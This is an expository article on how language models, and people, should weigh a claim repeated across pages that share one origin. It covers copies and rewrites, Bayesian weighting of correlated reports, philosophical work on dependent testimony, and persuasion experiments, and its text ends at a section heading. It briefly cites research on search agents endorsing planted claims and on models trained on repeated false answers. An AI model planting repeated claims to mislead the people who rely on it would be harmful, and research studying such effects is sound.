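# How language models weigh claims repeated across apparently independent sources

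## What does it mean for a language model to weigh sources?

Chatbots and AI search tools often read several web pages before answering a question. When those pages agree on a claim, that normally counts in its favour. How much it should count depends on where each page got its information.

Suppose a user asks whether a new household water filter removes lead. The model finds five pages, and the answer on four of them is yes. But three of those four are based on the manufacturer's press release, which two local newspapers printed unchanged and a home-improvement site paraphrased. The fourth is from a consumer magazine that bought the filter and tested it. On the fifth page, a university laboratory reports that most of the lead got through. The four-to-one majority of pages therefore reduces to two parties with their own information against one, and one of the two is selling the filter.

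Whether language models make the first count or the second is an empirical question, and most of the relevant experiments date from 2026. The question matters more as people rely on software to read for them. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only about 1% of the time.

### Training and context

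A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The program writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. After training, the weights hold a great deal of information about the world, so a model can name the capital of France without looking it up. Ordinary use does not change the weights.

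Anything newer or more obscure has to come from the context, the text the model receives with the question. The context holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any supplied documents. A model with the laboratory's findings in its context can use them in its answer, but its weights do not change, so the next user's conversation starts without those findings.

In the simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question, pastes the best few into the context and has the model answer from them. With a search agent, the model writes its own queries, looks at the results and may search again. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched,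 it sent about three queries per prompt and got back 43 web addresses on average, compared with 14 for DeepSeek. The filter case, with five pages, is therefore a small example. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825, so one product can answer a question from its model's weights while another answers it from web pages.

Users cannot tell from an answer's citations how many pages contributed to a claim. ChatGPT cited 13% of the URLs its searches returned, and Grok cited under 2%. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Amani and colleagues traced between 14% and 53% of the claims in the answers to pages the search returned but the answer did not cite.

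The model sees only part of each page. *InfoAgent* (2025) describes a research system that cuts every search result into chunks of 128 tokens, keeps the few that best match the query and has a second model condense them into a snippet. Among the commercial services that Chen and colleagues tested, xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a page, and none read text that appears only when the page runs JavaScript. A line such as "Source: company press release" at the foot of an article can easily be missing from what reaches the model. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test for search agents, includes default instructions to cross-check information from credible and diverse sources, but a model that doesn't see the source line may end up comparing several versions of one press release, which confirms only what the release contained.

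A language model can encounter a repeated claim in its training data or in its context. If a thousand sites carry the press release and a developer trains a model on all of them, each page can push the weights a little further towards the claim, and the effect stays for every later user. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) studies this case by continuing the training of small models on texts that repeat false answers to factual questions. In the other case, the repeated pages appear together in the context for one question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes a model, meaning its weights, from an instance, meaning the weights together with a particular context. In these terms, training changes the model, while retrieved pages change only the instance.

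On the context route, someone decides how to weight the sources before the model reads them. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that every choice about how to split pages or handle syndicated copies amounts to a rule for weighting evidence. A developer who passes along all five filter pages unmerged gives the press release three places in the context and the laboratory only one.

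### Reports, sources and copies

A *report* is one text that states a claim, so the search returned five reports. A *source* is the person or body from which a report's information comes, although people commonly call any linked page a source. The filter case has three sources: the manufacturer, the magazine's testers and the university laboratory. The two newspapers published the claim under their own names, but they are not sources on this question.

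A *copy* repeats an earlier report word for word or with light edits, as the two newspapers did. A *rewrite* repeats it in new words and adds no information, as the home-improvement site did. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) treats a rewrite as one kind of copy. Separate terms are more useful because software that compares wording can catch the newspapers but miss the home-improvement site. Such pages can come from news agencies and chains of papers under one owner, as well as from press releases. Metales and colleagues linked nearly one in five of the news articles they sampled to a near-copy at another outlet.

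*Independent reports* are reports whose authors gathered their information separately, so that, whatever the truth is, a mistake in one report makes a mistake in the other no more likely. Two competent laboratories will often agree because they are measuring the same thing, and that agreement does not make them dependent. The magazine and the university meet this condition if each bought its own filter and used its own equipment. If the manufacturer had sent both of them specially prepared units, their reports would not be independent, even though neither had copied from anyone.

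Reports have a *shared origin* when they derive from one source, whether or not they look alike. The three press-release pages have a shared origin. So do the reports of three journalists who each interview the company's chief engineer, although any one of them may mishear. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, model this range of cases in an artificial world. A hidden fact is either true or false, each of two sources has a version of it, and three reports per source repeat that version with varying accuracy. A verbatim copy adds no evidence there, but a report with errors of its own can add some, and probability theory determines exactly how much.

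*Provenance* is the record of where a report's information came from. It may be a credit line, a link to the press release, or a date that shows which text came first. In experiments, it is often a note or table that the researchers write themselves. If a newspaper prints a press release without credit, the page has no provenance for a model to use. Even good provenance doesn't establish whether a claim is true. As Metales and colleagues observe, ten independent reports can repeat the same error, and a single report can be right.

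### How researchers measure credence

*Credence* is the degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Researchers have to infer it from a model's output.

One way to measure how a model weighs sources is to look at the probabilities of the answer tokens. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, show a model two tables that conflict on one detail, ask which value is right, and offer the answers A and B. If the model gives token A a probability of 0.45, token B 0.15, and the rest to other tokens, they rescale the pair to sum to one, which gives A 0.75. They then attribute each table to a named source and ask again. If A's rescaled probability rises to 0.85, the source labels have raised it by 0.10. They run every pair in both orders, since models tend to favour an option for its position. Churina and colleagues use a similar method with whole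 answers. For the question of which animal runs fastest, they subtract the log-probability of "tiger" from that of "cheetah". If those are the only two answers considered, the difference is the *log-odds* of the right one, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability against it.

This measure registers changes that leave the printed answer the same, such as a move from 0.60 to 0.70. But its level depends heavily on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and varied only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 inside the prompt that had produced the answer. A single token probability therefore means little, and comparisons between prompts that differ in one respect are safer. The two-option format also hides how much probability a model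 would put on neither answer. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-32B, put 59% of its probability there on average when the tables named no source, while the OLMo-2 models put 1% or less.

Researchers can also ask a model to state a probability. This works even when they can't access the model's token probabilities, and it lets the model reason before it answers. Shao and colleagues use stated probabilities because they can compare each one with the exact probability in their artificial world. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models stated near-maximum confidence whether their answers were right or wrong. In an experiment on professional texts, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that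 the probabilities a model assigned to candidate phrases identified the right reading for 88.5% of 200 records, compared with 81.5% for the probabilities it wrote out.

Smolin and Wilder report more favourable results for stated probabilities, at least for strong models. They asked each model for 16 different judgements and decisions on each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. From the answers they inferred one underlying number per case and tested how well it predicted answers they had held back. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted those answers over 90% as well as the inferred number did. For weak models it did much worse. Stated probabilities therefore seem usable for today's leading models but doubtful for the small open models used in much of this research.

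A third measure is the share of claims that a model accepts as true. Metales and colleagues tell the model to act as a careful fact-checker, show it one-line reports attributed to invented newspapers such as the *Metro Tribune*, and count how often it answers True rather than False across 80 claims. One such claim is that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. This measure doesn't distinguish a slight lean from near-certainty, and it changes with the answer options. After a single report, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims about invented people when it had to choose between True and False, but 11% when it could also answer Unsure. Adding Unsure raised the smaller model phi4's acceptance rate from 21% to 33%, and phi4 stopped answering False entirely, so its earlier False answers evidently reflected a lack of evidence more than disbelief.

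A second model usually scores longer answers. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) uses a judge model to label whether an answer endorses a planted claim. A recommendation counts as an endorsement even if it is hedged, for example with advice to consult a professional. This is closer to what a user would take away, but it ignores all differences in how strongly answers endorse the claim.

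Finally, researchers count flips, which are answers that change when the documents change. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset for this purpose with 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and 15,058 retrieved documents. A flip count misses changes in probability that don't cross 0.5, so it includes a move from 0.49 to 0.51 but not one from 0.55 to 0.95. Some flips also happen by chance. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and the line of reasoning a model happened to take accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities it gave. When answers vary randomly like this, researchers need to compare the flip rate with reruns in which nothing changed.

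"Belief" here means only these measured dispositions. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) addresses the separate question of whether models have credences in a fuller sense, and concludes that such credences are "at best a plausible explanation" of what models can do.

All these measures are hard to interpret because a model's answer mixes what it reads with what it already learned. If it rejects five pages that say Marseille is the capital of France, the experiment has mostly measured its training. Many researchers therefore invent the people and places. Schuster and colleagues start from 373 fictional entities and change one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, to get 7,440 pairs of equally plausible conflicting descriptions. They also invent the sources, putting fictional towns into common newspaper titles and excluding the names of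 people who have an English Wikipedia page.

The precaution seems to work. Without a report, no model that Metales and colleagues tested accepted more than 1% of the false claims about invented people, and with reports the models accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates. So the reports were changing the answers. The near-zero acceptance rate without reports also shows that models in this format answer False when they have no information about a claim, whereas a credence would be closer to one half.

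Experiments on invented people are less realistic because real articles carry hedges and context, real outlets have reputations, and real disputes are seldom between two equally plausible answers. Metales and colleagues warn against reading their acceptance rates as those of a working fact-checker. They also found that prior knowledge appeared to matter most when the claims concerned known facts, so experiments on invented people probably overstate how much the same reports would influence a model on a subject it knows well.

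## How much should one more agreeing source count?

A reader who knows how reliable each report is and how the reports' errors are related can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much one more agreeing source should count. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

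Suppose that reports on water filters are right 65% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. A report that the filter removes lead then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. It moves a reader from even odds, a credence of 0.50, to odds of 1.86 to 1, a credence of 0.65. Each further independent report multiplies the odds by 1.86, so two reports bring credence to 0.78 and three to 0.86. Each independent report therefore adds the same amount, about 0.62, to the natural logarithm of the odds.

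A copy adds no evidence. If a newspaper prints whatever the manufacturer sends it, the article would appear whether or not the filter works. For a reader who has already seen the press release, the article therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, and forty such reprints leave the reader's credence at 0.65.

### Partly dependent reports

Many reports fall between these extremes, such as those of the three journalists who each interview the company's chief engineer. Their accounts fit the artificial world of Shao and colleagues, who fix each report's reliability at 0.65 and vary the correlation between the errors of reports from one source, from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies).

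At a correlation of 0.3, their equations make the engineer right 74.9% of the time and each journalist wrong about what he said 19.9% of the time. Suppose all three write that the filter works. If it does work, this can happen in two ways. Either the engineer was right and all three heard him correctly, which has a probability of 0.749 × 0.801³, or he was wrong and all three misheard him, at 0.251 × 0.199³. Together these come to 0.387. If the filter does not work, the same three articles have a probability of 0.135. The likelihood ratio is 0.387/0.135, or 2.87, and a reader who started from even odds ends at 0.74. In log-odds, the three articles weigh as much as 1.702 independent reports. The weights at all four correlations that Shao and colleagues use, in units of one independent report, are:

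| Correlation of errors | Second report adds | Third report adds | All three weigh | Credence from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 0.69 |
| 1 (copies) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.65 |

The third report adds so little because two matching accounts already make it fairly clear what the engineer said. More reports can only make the reader surer of what he said, and he is right 74.9% of the time. The reader's credence in his claim therefore can't rise above 74.9%, and three reports bring it close to that limit.

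If two journalists report yes and one reports no, the three reports together count exactly as much as a single yes, because one yes cancels the no. This holds at every correlation below 1, so in this world the correlation affects only how much agreement counts.

For numerical estimates, such as several measurements of the lead left in the water, there is a simpler formula. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then k sources are worth

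k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The reasoning is short. Averaging k independent estimates divides the variance of the error by k. When the errors are correlated, part of each error recurs in the other k − 1 estimates, and the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Dividing k by that factor gives the number of independent estimates whose average would be equally precise.

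Ten sources correlated at 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. A hundred are worth 1.98. The limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so here it is 2. Even with a weak correlation of 0.1, no number of sources is worth more than ten independent ones.

The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. For three agreeing reports it gives 1.875 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.364 at 0.6, somewhat more than the exact weights in the table. In both calculations, a shared source limits how much evidence the reports can provide, however many agree. The same limit undermines an argument for large juries. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a big enough jury is almost certain to be right if the jurors judge independently and each is better than chance. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, recounts a reply by Dietrich and List (2004) that this guarantee fails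 when all the jurors judge from the same evidence, since that evidence can mislead even the best of them.

Bara studies AI agents, and the title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant creates many identities. When several agents read one document, their reports can share errors because the document is wrong or because the agents run on the same model and misread it in the same way. Bara measured both effects using memos about 300 invented companies. A small language model had to work out each company's quarterly revenue from three figures in a memo, up to 32 times per memo. Averaging 32 readings cut the variance of the estimate by 18%, compared with the roughly 65% expected if the reading errors had been independent. Bara estimates the correlation between the model's reading errors at 0.72. With his estimates in the formula above, 32 readings of one memo are equivalent to about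 1.2 independent reports.

Ignoring the correlation leads to severe overconfidence, and people make this error too. When Bara's calculation treated all 32 readings as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. When the same treatment was applied to sixteen memos from independent sources, with one reading of each, the intervals contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

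### Why the reports' content cannot settle it

All these calculations require the correlation, which a reader of web pages seldom knows. Bara proves, using an example with only two reports, that no procedure can always recover the information it needs from the pages alone.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two reports, each right with probability 0.7, both affirm it. If the second report is a copy of the first, the correct credence is 0.70, the same as after one report. If the reports are independent, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The correct credence is then 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

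A rule that uses only the content and reliability of the two reports must give the same credence in both cases, because those inputs are identical. But the correct credences differ, so the rule is wrong in at least one case. Its larger error is smallest when it answers 0.772, halfway between the correct values, which leaves it off by 0.072 in each case. A rule that chooses its answer at random still has an average error of at least 0.072 in at least one case. The argument works for any reliability p strictly between 0.5 and 1, because the correct credence is p for a copied pair and p²/[p² + (1 − p)²], which is always higher, for an independent pair.

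The proof does not rule out good guesses. Suppose the reader knows that half of all such pairs are copies. Both reports affirm the claim in 50% of copied pairs but only 29% of independent pairs, because independent reports sometimes disagree. When both reports affirm it, the probability that one is a copy therefore rises from 50% to 63%, and the correct credence in the claim is 0.75. That credence is right on average over many pairs, but it is too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one.

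Similar wording can be a clue to copying, as Bara grants, but copied claims can be reworded, and two laboratories can publish the same finding in nearly the same words. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the text, such as provenance. Even then, two reports with separate, well-documented sources can share an unrecorded cause of error, as when two sensors are exposed to the same noise. If a language model rewriting a press release corrects a mistake using what it learned in training, its version contains information that the release lacked and is no longer just a rewrite.

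### When unanimity counts against a claim

In the example with two reports, agreement was a sign of copying. With more reports, this effect can grow so strong that another agreeing report lowers credence in the claim.

In the earlier example, each report is 65% reliable and the reader starts from even odds. Suppose the reader now allows a 1% chance that a single party wrote every report, after tossing a coin to decide whether to affirm or deny the claim, and a 99% chance that the reports are independent. The probability that all *n* reports affirm the claim is then 0.99 × 0.65ⁿ + 0.005 if the claim is true and 0.99 × 0.35ⁿ + 0.005 if it is false. The 0.005 is the 1% chance of a single author times the one-half chance that the coin favoured the claim. It stays constant as reports accumulate, while the other terms shrink fast, because independent reports of this quality would almost never agree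 twenty times in a row.

| Reports, all affirming | Credence if surely independent | Probability of a single author | Credence with the 1% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 43% | 0.78 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | 98% | 0.51 |

Credence peaks at five reports and then falls, because by twenty the reader should be nearly certain that they all came from one party, whose opinion was decided by a coin flip. Lowering the initial suspicion to one in 10,000 only delays the fall, and credence still drops to 0.82 by twenty reports.

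The coin toss is a simplification. In general, credence moves towards the probability that the single party backs the true side. If that probability is only 20%, as it might be for a fraudster, credence after twenty unanimous reports is about 0.21, well below where the reader began.

In one case from *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016), archaeologists test a Roman pot for a trace element that marks British clay. The test is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. As positive results accumulate, the probability that the pot is British rises until the fifth test, then falls back towards one half. A test that errs so often is unlikely to produce a long run of positives, so contamination explains such a run better.

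Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police identity parades, using error rates from experiments with mock witnesses. If 1% of parades are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not, then no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% probable. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They also find a precedent in the Talmud, under which a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin condemned him.

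A dissenting report can therefore make the claim it contradicts more credible. The coin-toss example assumes that a single author would never write on both sides, so nineteen reports in favour and one against rule out a single author, and credence in the claim jumps from 0.51 to above 0.9999. But the assumption could fail, because a party that knew how its readers reasoned could plant the dissenting report too.

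### Do numbers count when believers depend on one another?

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its contents are true. Wittgenstein was discussing the attempt to check a memory against itself, but a reader who counts reprints as separate sources makes the same mistake.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice who faces two disagreeing experts should side with the one whom more experts support. He doubts it, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To show that the followers add nothing, he splits the likelihood ratio for two believers into two factors. The first is the guru's own likelihood ratio. The second is the probability that a follower agrees with the guru when the guru is right, divided by the probability that he agrees when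 the guru is wrong. For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the second factor is 1 and his agreement doesn't change the novice's odds.

A follower who adopts only 80% of the guru's true opinions and 80% of the false ones also contributes a factor of 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second person's agreement adds weight only if they would have been less likely to agree had the first person been wrong.

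This can happen without any contact between the two, as when both see the same event from different places. It can also happen when one learns the claim from the other, so long as the second person considers objections that the first never thought of. In an example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019), Beth and Chad are sitting a logic exam, and Chad copies Beth's answer. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so the odds that her answer is correct are 5 to 1. If Chad copies blindly, the odds stay at 5 to 1. If he instead checks the answer, corrects half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, he agrees with her every time she is right and half the time she is wrong. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds to 10 to 1, a credence of 0.91. If he had solved the problem independently with Beth's accuracy, the odds would have risen to 25 to 1.

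In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) goes further and rejects the principle that a wholly dependent believer can never add support. Alves and Posselt explain his objection with the example of a weather forecaster in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, an overview in Portuguese. Suppose she predicts that tomorrow will be cold, and many sensible people accept her forecasts without checking them. They may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are poor at meteorology. If so, their trust is evidence that she is reliable, and therefore that tomorrow will be cold. Coady thinks Goldman was wrong to hold the probabilities fixed while the novice learns who trusts whom.

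Suppose the novice thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, with 90% of her forecasts right, or no better than a coin toss. If cold and mild days are equally common, the novice should have 0.70 credence in a cold day when the forecaster predicts one. The novice then meets a man who follows the forecaster, and knows that people like him follow 80% of good forecasters and 40% of useless ones. The probability that the forecaster is good rises from one half to two thirds, and the credence in a cold day rises from 0.70 to 0.77. The man has not looked at the sky, so his agreement is evidence only about the forecaster's reliability, and it would have added nothing if the novice had already known exactly how reliable she was.

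Goldman's ratio, applied to what the novice knows, gives the same answer. A forecaster who turns out to be wrong is more likely to be a useless one, and useless forecasters have fewer followers. For the novice, an uncritical follower is therefore more likely to agree with a correct forecast than with a false one. Coady is right that uncritical acceptance of a particular forecast can carry information, and Goldman's test explains why. The same holds for a newspaper that reprints press releases. A reprint adds nothing if the editor prints every release, but if she prints only those from companies that have proved truthful, it is some evidence that the manufacturer is truthful, even though nobody at the paper tested the product.

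This extra evidence can also run out. If each new follower chose the forecaster because she already had many followers, the later ones are little evidence of her quality. Economists call such a sequence an information cascade. Coady, who defends going by the numbers with qualifications, uses the idea to identify what he thinks is true in Goldman's position.

Jennifer Lackey (2013) also holds that dependent believers can count for more than one. As Barnett explains her view, people can rely on a source with or without exercising their own judgement. An autonomous believer considers how reliable the source is, watches for signs of error and compares its reports with what they already believe. Lackey argues that such a believer's agreement adds support even if the belief rests wholly on the source. She thinks a parrot's agreement adds none because the parrot is irrational and so not the expert's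 equal, an explanation that needs no special principle about dependence.

Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies anyone. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people tell it from the way chickens strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and no one ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and the millions judge it male. Everyone is rational, and the millions may each have discovered their method alone. Even so, an observer has no more reason to think the chicken male than female, because anyone who had heard one of the millions' judgments could have predicted the rest.

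On Barnett's account, one opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. Chad's decision to copy Beth's exam answer is informative to an observer who doesn't yet know whether he considers her reliable. But if the observer already knows that Chad has vetted and approved her, his matching answer is predictable and adds no evidence.

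A source's answer can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. Barnett describes a Chad who rolls a die, copies Beth unless it shows a six, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. Nobody can predict what he will write, and he is usually right if Beth is, but his answer is worthless to anyone who has seen hers. Barnett explains this by separating what Chad's answer reveals about Beth from what it reveals about the die. Goldman's ratio gives the result more directly. This Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement has a factor of 1.

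Dependence is therefore different from uncritical copying. The chicken experts are dependent as evidence even though none of them copied another. The Chad who corrects half of Beth's mistakes does copy her, but he still contributes something. To weigh a repeated claim on the web, a reader needs to know who took the text from whom, whether the people who repeated it would have dropped it if it were false, and whether writers who never met relied on the same method or data.

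Often the reader knows none of this and has to assume something. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice without evidence to the contrary may assume that, given whether a claim is true, one expert's believing it doesn't change the chance that another does. Each agreeing expert would then count in full. Goldman rejects this default because people in the same field so often get their views, directly or indirectly, from the same person or group. A novice who knows how common this is has no right to assume independence, and a small group of reliable experts who reached their views separately can outweigh a much larger group that did not.

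## When do several sources persuade people more than one?

How people encounter sources largely determines whether they discount agreement that has a shared origin. Several speakers heard in one sitting persuade an audience more than one speaker does, if they seem independent and make different arguments. People also believe a claim more when they come across it several times among other material, but in that case it usually matters little whether one person or several people repeat it. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models.

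### Three speakers with three arguments

A proposal with more supporters usually comes with more reasons, so it is hard to tell which persuades an audience. Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty separated the two effects in *Effects of Source Magnification of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes* (1981). They showed students videotaped speakers who wanted the university to introduce comprehensive exams for seniors. Each student saw either one speaker or three, and heard either one argument or three.

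Students who saw three speakers give three different arguments favoured the exams more than students in any of the other three groups. Three speakers who shared one argument were no more persuasive than a single speaker, and a single speaker was little more persuasive with three arguments than with one.

Harkins and Petty attributed the difference to how much the students thought about what they heard. When asked to write down their thoughts, students who had seen three speakers each give a different argument listed more favourable thoughts. On this account, viewers pay fresh attention to each new speaker and think about the argument if it is new. If they have already heard it, they have little left to think about. A single speaker who gives three arguments offers new material but doesn't renew viewers' attention.

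If extra thought causes the gain, extra speakers should harm a weak case, because people who think harder also notice more flaws. Harkins and Petty also found that when the arguments were poor, three speakers persuaded students less than one did. The gain should also disappear when people are distracted. In *The Multiple Source Effect in Persuasion* (1981), Harkins and Petty gave some students a second task to do while listening. Students without the task again found three speakers more persuasive than one speaker with the same three arguments, but distracted students did not. Even a distracted person can notice that three people spoke, so the students were probably not just counting speakers.

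This reasoning belongs to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Petty developed with John Cacioppo. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments. People do more of it when they care about the issue and can follow the arguments. Whether they change their minds then depends on the quality of the arguments. When they think little about the arguments, they rely more on cues that don't require studying them, such as a speaker's reputation or the fact that many people agree. The number of speakers could serve as a cue or prompt people to think. The results with weak arguments and with distraction both suggest that it prompts thinking, at least for people watching a tape.

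In *Information Utility and the Multiple Source Effect* (1987), Harkins and Petty proposed that a new speaker's argument seems worth thinking about because people expect separate speakers to draw on separate knowledge. When the researchers described the three speakers as a committee that had worked together, the advantage over a single speaker disappeared. The advantage also depended on whether the speakers seemed to have different perspectives.

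People in these experiments responded to apparent independence by examining the arguments more closely, which makes a claim more persuasive only if the arguments are good. This differs from probability theory, which gives an independent report its full weight even if it brings no new argument. Three independent reviewers who recommended the water filter for poor reasons might leave a reader more doubtful than one such reviewer would. The three pages based on the manufacturer's press release resemble the three speakers who shared one argument, and an attentive reader who saw all three together should gain little from the extra two.

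### Repetition without a new source

Most people see a news headline in the morning and a version of it two days later, with many other things in between. In those conditions, people rate a statement as truer because they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first showed that repeating a statement makes people more likely to believe it. Students rated the truth of 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart, and 20 of the statements appeared every time. The average rating of those 20 rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements did not show this rise. The students could tell true statements from false ones to some extent, but repetition raised their ratings of true and false statements equally.

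Later researchers have replicated the effect in dozens of experiments. In a meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated its size at *f* = 0.25, equivalent to a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions. The usual explanation is processing fluency, meaning that people process familiar statements more easily and treat that ease as a sign of truth. This can be reasonable, since they may have learned from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true. But the effect also occurs when people know a statement is repeated. Bacon (1979) told some participants that certain statements came from an earlier session of the same experiment, and this weakened the effect only slightly.

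Another explanation, which would make the effect look more rational, is that people may remember hearing a claim, forget where, and assume it came from someone else, so that each repetition feels like another source. Roggeveen and Johar (2002) tested this idea in *Perceived Source Variability Versus Familiarity*, using customer testimonials for invented Australian products, such as a shampoo that "leaves hair shiny with no residue". In one experiment, 80 students read testimonials in two sessions, 20 minutes apart. Some testimonials came from the same customer both times and others from a different customer each time.

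On a seven-point scale, the students rated a testimonial 3.87 when it came from one customer and they had not seen it before. They rated repeated testimonials 4.30 when the customer was the same and 4.29 when the customer was different. But they hardly noticed whether the customer had changed. When asked how many customers had made each repeated claim, they answered 1.36 on average for one customer and 1.42 for two. They gave somewhat higher ratings to claims they attributed to two people than to claims they attributed to one, 4.24 against 4.06, but they may have attributed a claim to more people because they already found it convincing.

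Roggeveen and Johar therefore made the sources much more obvious in their last experiment. They attributed the testimonials to consumer groups, put the group's name above every claim and told the students whether it was the same group as before. Sixty students took part, and the experiment had three sessions. For claims that sounded implausible, the average rating on a nine-point scale was 4.19 when the claim was new, 4.68 after one group had made it three times, and 5.24 after three groups had made it once each. For plausible claims, neither kind of repetition raised the ratings.

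Roggeveen and Johar conclude that several sources persuade people more than one when a claim is hard to believe. Their evidence is weak. The rise from 4.19 to 5.24 is significant on a one-sided test but would not be on the more common two-sided test, and they report no direct comparison of three groups with one group repeated. The idea is still sensible, because a reader who already finds a claim plausible has less reason to ask who supports it.

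Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, ran larger experiments on the same question, with 718 participants in the United States. They collected four headlines from different outlets for each of 36 real events, such as a shipment of bananas that reached Canadian grocery stores with cocaine inside. Participants first rated how interesting the headlines were. In this phase, headlines about 24 of the events appeared three times each, in random order. Participants then rated the truth of one headline about each of the 36 events, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), without seeing who had shared it.

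In the first experiment, the three earlier appearances either had identical wording or came from three different outlets' headlines, and participants saw no source. In the second, the wording stayed the same, but a photograph showed who had shared the headline, either one person three times or three people once each. The third experiment compared one person repeating the same words with three people using different words. No experiment included one person rephrasing a headline.

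| What varied | Participants | New headline | Same each time | Different each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 262 | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| Person | 229 | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Wording and person | 227 | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Repetition raised the ratings by 0.13 to 0.20 points, or roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. Varying the wording or the person made no detectable difference. The data were 8 to 12 times more probable if the two kinds of repetition had equal effects than if they did not. In the third experiment, where three people had the best chance of looking independent, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for their advantage over one person was 0.08 points, less than half of what repetition added.

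Poor memory explains only part of this. In the second experiment, participants thought on average that 1.92 people had shared a headline when one person had shared it three times, and 2.11 when three people had shared it. But even the third of participants who remembered best believed both kinds of headline equally. In the last experiment, Pillai and Fazio also asked what percentage of social media users would believe each headline. The average estimate was higher for repeated headlines than for new ones (56.2%), but almost the same whether one person had repeated the headline (60.0%) or three people had shared it (59.9%).

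Weaver and colleagues (2007) had found a similar result with opinions. Their participants saw an opinion once, three times from one person, or three times from three people, and then estimated how common it was. Repetition made an opinion seem more common even when only one person had voiced it.

Pillai and Fazio's participants may have been reasonable to ignore the number of people. The photographs showed strangers who had shared a headline, and when asked why, only 11.5% of participants suggested that the strangers believed it or thought it was accurate. If sharing a headline is not a sign of believing it, the number of people who share it does not show how many believe it. The headlines were also true and moderately plausible, so the experiments did not test whether several sources help with implausible claims, as Roggeveen and Johar thought they might.

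### Do people notice a shared origin?

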